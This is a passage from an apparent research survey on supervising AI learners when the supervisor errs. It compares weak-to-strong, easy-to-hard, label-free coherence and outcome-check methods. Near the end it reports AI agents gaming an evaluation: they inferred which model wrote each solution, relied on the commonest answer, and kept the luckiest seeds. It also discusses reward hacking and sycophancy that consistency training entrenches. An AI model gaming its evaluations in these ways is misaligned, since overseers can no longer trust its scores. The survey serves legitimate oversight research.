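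A later theoretical paper, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), argues that a learner inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. For example, a supervisor that mislabels 10 percent of cases at random may do less harm than one that mislabels 5 percent by a simple rule, such as always accepting the longer answer. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work for why learners surpass their supervisors, including greater capacity, stronger constraints on what the learner can fit, and stopping training before the learner absorbs the errors. None of these would make the learner favor the truth over a systematic error that is easy to learn.

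*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors that are systematically biased by unbalanced data. It proposes retraining the learner on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that gives less weight to surprising labels. As with the confidence term, this helps only if the learner's confident answers are mostly right.

AI agents have since found much better methods for a small version of the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model with labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

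One of the agents' ideas, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies from example to example. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the method relies more on the larger model's opinion, a case-by-case correction that a single overall error rate can't provide. But when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the improvement was only half a point, which could have been chance. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels, although the researchers suspect they asked for those preferences in too simple a way.

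The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a program that scored them against correct labels. A developer whose supervisor can't judge the cases has no such program.

The supervisors in these experiments made mistakes because they were small. The test examples came from existing datasets, and nobody searched for cases that the supervisor would get wrong. On such cases, the average PGR matters less than how often the learner gives the right answer when its supervisor doesn't.

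### From easy cases to hard ones

Another option, called easy-to-hard generalization, is to collect labels only where the supervisor is reliable and hope that the learner applies the same standard to harder cases. For example, a supervisor who can't check a 20,000-line program might label only 20-line ones. This avoids training on the supervisor's errors, but the learner gets no guidance on the harder cases.

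Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, list earlier studies in which easy training data did almost as well as hard data on hard tests, and others in which the hardest data did best. They suspect that part of the disagreement comes from using people's judgments of difficulty, so they instead estimated how hard each question is for AI from the results of thousands of language models on six datasets. They sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

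Training helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes a model did worse than it had without training. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or answer length, mostly had little relation to difficulty for the models. This complicates the basic idea, because the supervisor needs cases that are easy for a person to label, and these may be a mix of easy and hard for the learner.

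Two studies of reinforcement learning got different results when they trained models on easier problems and tested them on harder ones. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0 percent of level 4 mathematics problems after training only on levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9 percent after training on all five levels. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on easier problems did not improve on harder ones, and training on the two hardest levels gave the best results overall. The learner's ability may explain part of the difference, since a small model learns little from problems it never solves. In both studies, the hard problems had known answers. A developer whose supervisor can't judge the hard cases must instead choose between training on easy cases alone and adding hard cases with doubtful labels.

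*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes EasyRL, a method for training on hard problems that have no labels. It starts with 2,000 fairly easy mathematics problems with answers and 18,000 harder ones without. The model first trains on the easy problems by reinforcement learning, then attempts each hard problem twice. If the two answers match, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. If they differ, the model reviews them and may settle on one. Problems on which it remains too uncertain wait for the next round, when a better version of the model tries again. EasyRL therefore combines easy-to-hard generalization with a form of deferral.

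The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 38.5 |
| 2,000 easy problems with answers | 35.7 | 43.3 |
| EasyRL, three rounds | 40.3 | 50.6 |
| All 20,000 problems with answers | 39.5 | 49.5 |

EasyRL clearly did better than training with the easy problems alone. Its lead over training with all the answers is too small to mean much. Two of the tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer on each would account for the lead.

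Two matching answers are also weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. Two attempts will both be right 9 percent of the time and both give the common wrong answer 25 percent of the time. When they match on either of these answers, the pseudo-label is wrong in about 74 percent of cases. Deferral doesn't help here, because the model's uncertainty is too low to trigger it. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy on the hard problems rose along with consistency over the three rounds, so such problems were probably not typical of their data. They chose the hard problems by published difficulty ratings, but an adversarial search for confident mistakes would find many more problems of this kind.

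EasyRL also depends on easy and hard problems differing mainly in degree. A long contest problem uses much of the same algebra as a short one. But a supervisor can't teach a model to recognize a hidden backdoor by labeling programs that are too short to hide one.

### Answers that predict one another

It is also possible to train without any labels from the supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a whole dataset by looking for the set of answers that fit together best. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives each possible set of labels a score:

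$$U = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labeled cases}) - C$$

The sum is large if the model can predict each label y from the other cases and their labels. C is the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked "true". α sets the balance between the sum and C. Without C, the model could get a high score by giving every case the same label, which would be very easy to predict.

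In one example from the paper, the model has to label four statements as true or false. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two make the same kind of comparison between cheating on a program's tests and writing correct code. The rule against contradictions allows only one true statement in each pair. Of the remaining ways to label the statements, the most predictable for the model is the one that treats both honesty and correct code as more harmless, because it fits the concept of harmlessness the model already has.

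The method starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, because trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. It fixes any contradictions, keeps changes that improve the score, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the result was only moderately worse.

The table compares models trained on these labels with models trained on existing ones.

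| Task | Accuracy with existing labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

Each existing label for the third task came from one human annotator, and the labels for the other tasks were the correct answers. The fourth task comes closest to a case the supervisor cannot judge, because people got only 60 percent of the test examples right. The result on the second task shows that a model can avoid repeating a popular mistake that it has presumably read many times.

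The researchers also trained a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 with a reward model that had learned only from such labels. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A reward model for Claude Opus 4 scored the assistants, so the scores measure agreement with Anthropic's usual standards rather than with the truth.

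The method fails when the model doesn't already have the right concept. Wen and colleagues made up a person who likes poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. Its labels matched that person's preferences no better than chance, because its idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of training succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the data well, but an adversarial search looks for cases where it doesn't.

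A model may also have the right concept while another is more salient. Canavan and colleagues took mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added a remark that somebody agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of most label-free and easy-to-hard methods by more than 10 points. In another test, where the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The methods tested included one related to Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute, but not Internal Coherence Maximization itself.

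They also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores, just as a supervisor would choose "I cannot tell". Instead, every method scored the opinions about as confidently as the mathematics. Combining easy labeled examples with label-free training only partly helped.

The researchers could see the failures in tests like these because they had the correct answers. A developer who uses such a method because nobody can judge the cases would see only a coherent set of labels, and a model can produce perfectly coherent labels by sorting statements by party. Canavan and colleagues built their datasets to be difficult, so their work is the closest thing to an adversarial test of label-free training, but they did not search automatically for cases on which a particular method fails.

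### When consistency makes a fault worse

Internal Coherence Maximization is one of a group of methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example across several attempts at a question or several wordings of it. If the model has a consistent fault, this training may reinforce it.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods, though not Internal Coherence Maximization. They trained open models to have one of four faults and then applied consistency training. One fault was sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. A sycophantic model might agree with a user who says the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

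In 63 percent of runs, consistency training reduced reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. In 72 percent, it reduced emergent misalignment, a general tendency to harmful behavior that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. But it reduced sycophancy in only 25 percent, and usually made it worse. Reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews fell about half the time, as expected by chance.

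Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable a fault is. The cheating models tried many different tricks, so their answers disagreed and training tended to remove the tricks. The sycophantic models praised the user in much the same way each time. If this is right, consistency training removes faults that vary and keeps those that recur, as a majority vote among raters would.

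The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. When the models trained on their own first answers, with no selection, sycophancy stayed about the same, which suggests that selecting for agreement caused the increase. But in most settings, the answers the methods scored highly were hardly more likely to be faulty than the others, so selection can't explain most of the other changes. Africa and Mani think those other changes came mainly from differences between the new training answers and the model's usual ones.

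Instruction tuning beforehand can offer some protection. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of two Llama models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. However, scores on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from almost zero to an average of 0.113. The researchers deliberately induced all four faults and didn't use an adversarial search to choose the training cases. They recommend looking for failures again after consistency training, but this search would need a supervisor that can recognize them.

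### Checking the outcome

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so no one has to judge the case. A simulator shows whether a car crashed, a set of tests shows whether a program returns the right values, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Fatigue and persuasive writing don't affect these checks. *Absolute Zero* uses this kind of check by running the code. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey such methods and point out that the rules, reference answers and environments behind them may still come from people.

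Someone therefore has to be able to write the check correctly. The billing program described earlier divides hours by 24 to count days, so it misses a late fee when the clocks go forward. The supervisor might ask for a formal proof that the program charges the fee whenever a payment is more than 30 days late. A formal proof requires an exact definition of "days late". If the supervisor also defines it as the number of hours divided by 24, rounded down, the specification contains the same mistake as the program, and the learner can give a valid proof that the program meets the specification.

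The proof still makes the supervisor's job much easier. The specification may be only ten lines long, while the program has 20,000. An expert on calendars can review the specification once, and it applies to every version of the program the learner writes. With labels, the supervisor would have to look for the mistake in each version.

Mathematical statements can be flawed in a similar way. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that type has no negative values. A supervisor who overlooks this might ask for a proof that a − b + b always equals a. That is true in ordinary arithmetic but false for Lean's natural numbers, so no proof exists and the case is invalid. A failed search for a proof doesn't show whether the statement is false or just hard to prove. The system can also search for a disproof, but it may find neither a proof nor a disproof.

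Tests leave more room for error because they cover only some inputs. The billing bug matters only when a customer pays exactly 31 days after the bill and the clocks go forward in between. Suppose a program generates tests with random billing dates and payments between 1 and 60 days later, all at noon. Each test has about a 0.14 percent chance of exposing the bug. A hundred tests have about a 13 percent chance, and a thousand have about a 76 percent chance. Each test also needs the correct number of days, and if its author computes that by dividing hours by 24, no number of tests will expose the bug. The review of SWE-Bench Pro showed that professionals often get tests wrong too.

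A simulator can correctly show what happens in its simulated world, but that world can differ from the real one. Even when the simulation is exact, the scoring can reward the wrong outcome. In Road Runner, for example, it rewarded the bird's dying at the right moment.

Learners find such gaps because training rewards them for it. The agents that searched for better weak-to-strong methods could not see the test labels, but they found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with the research problem. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. On the programming data, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually right. They also repeated runs with different random seeds and kept the luckiest. Limiting the number of submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely strict. Wen, Qiu and colleagues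 conclude that the hard part of this kind of research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

Of the four alternatives, outcome checks have the best record on adversarially selected cases. Training on cases that an adversary found and a program checked made the learner more reliable in both Go and the KING driving experiment, though KataGo still lost to new attacks. These checks were easy to write because nobody disputes who won a game of Go or whether two simulated cars collided.
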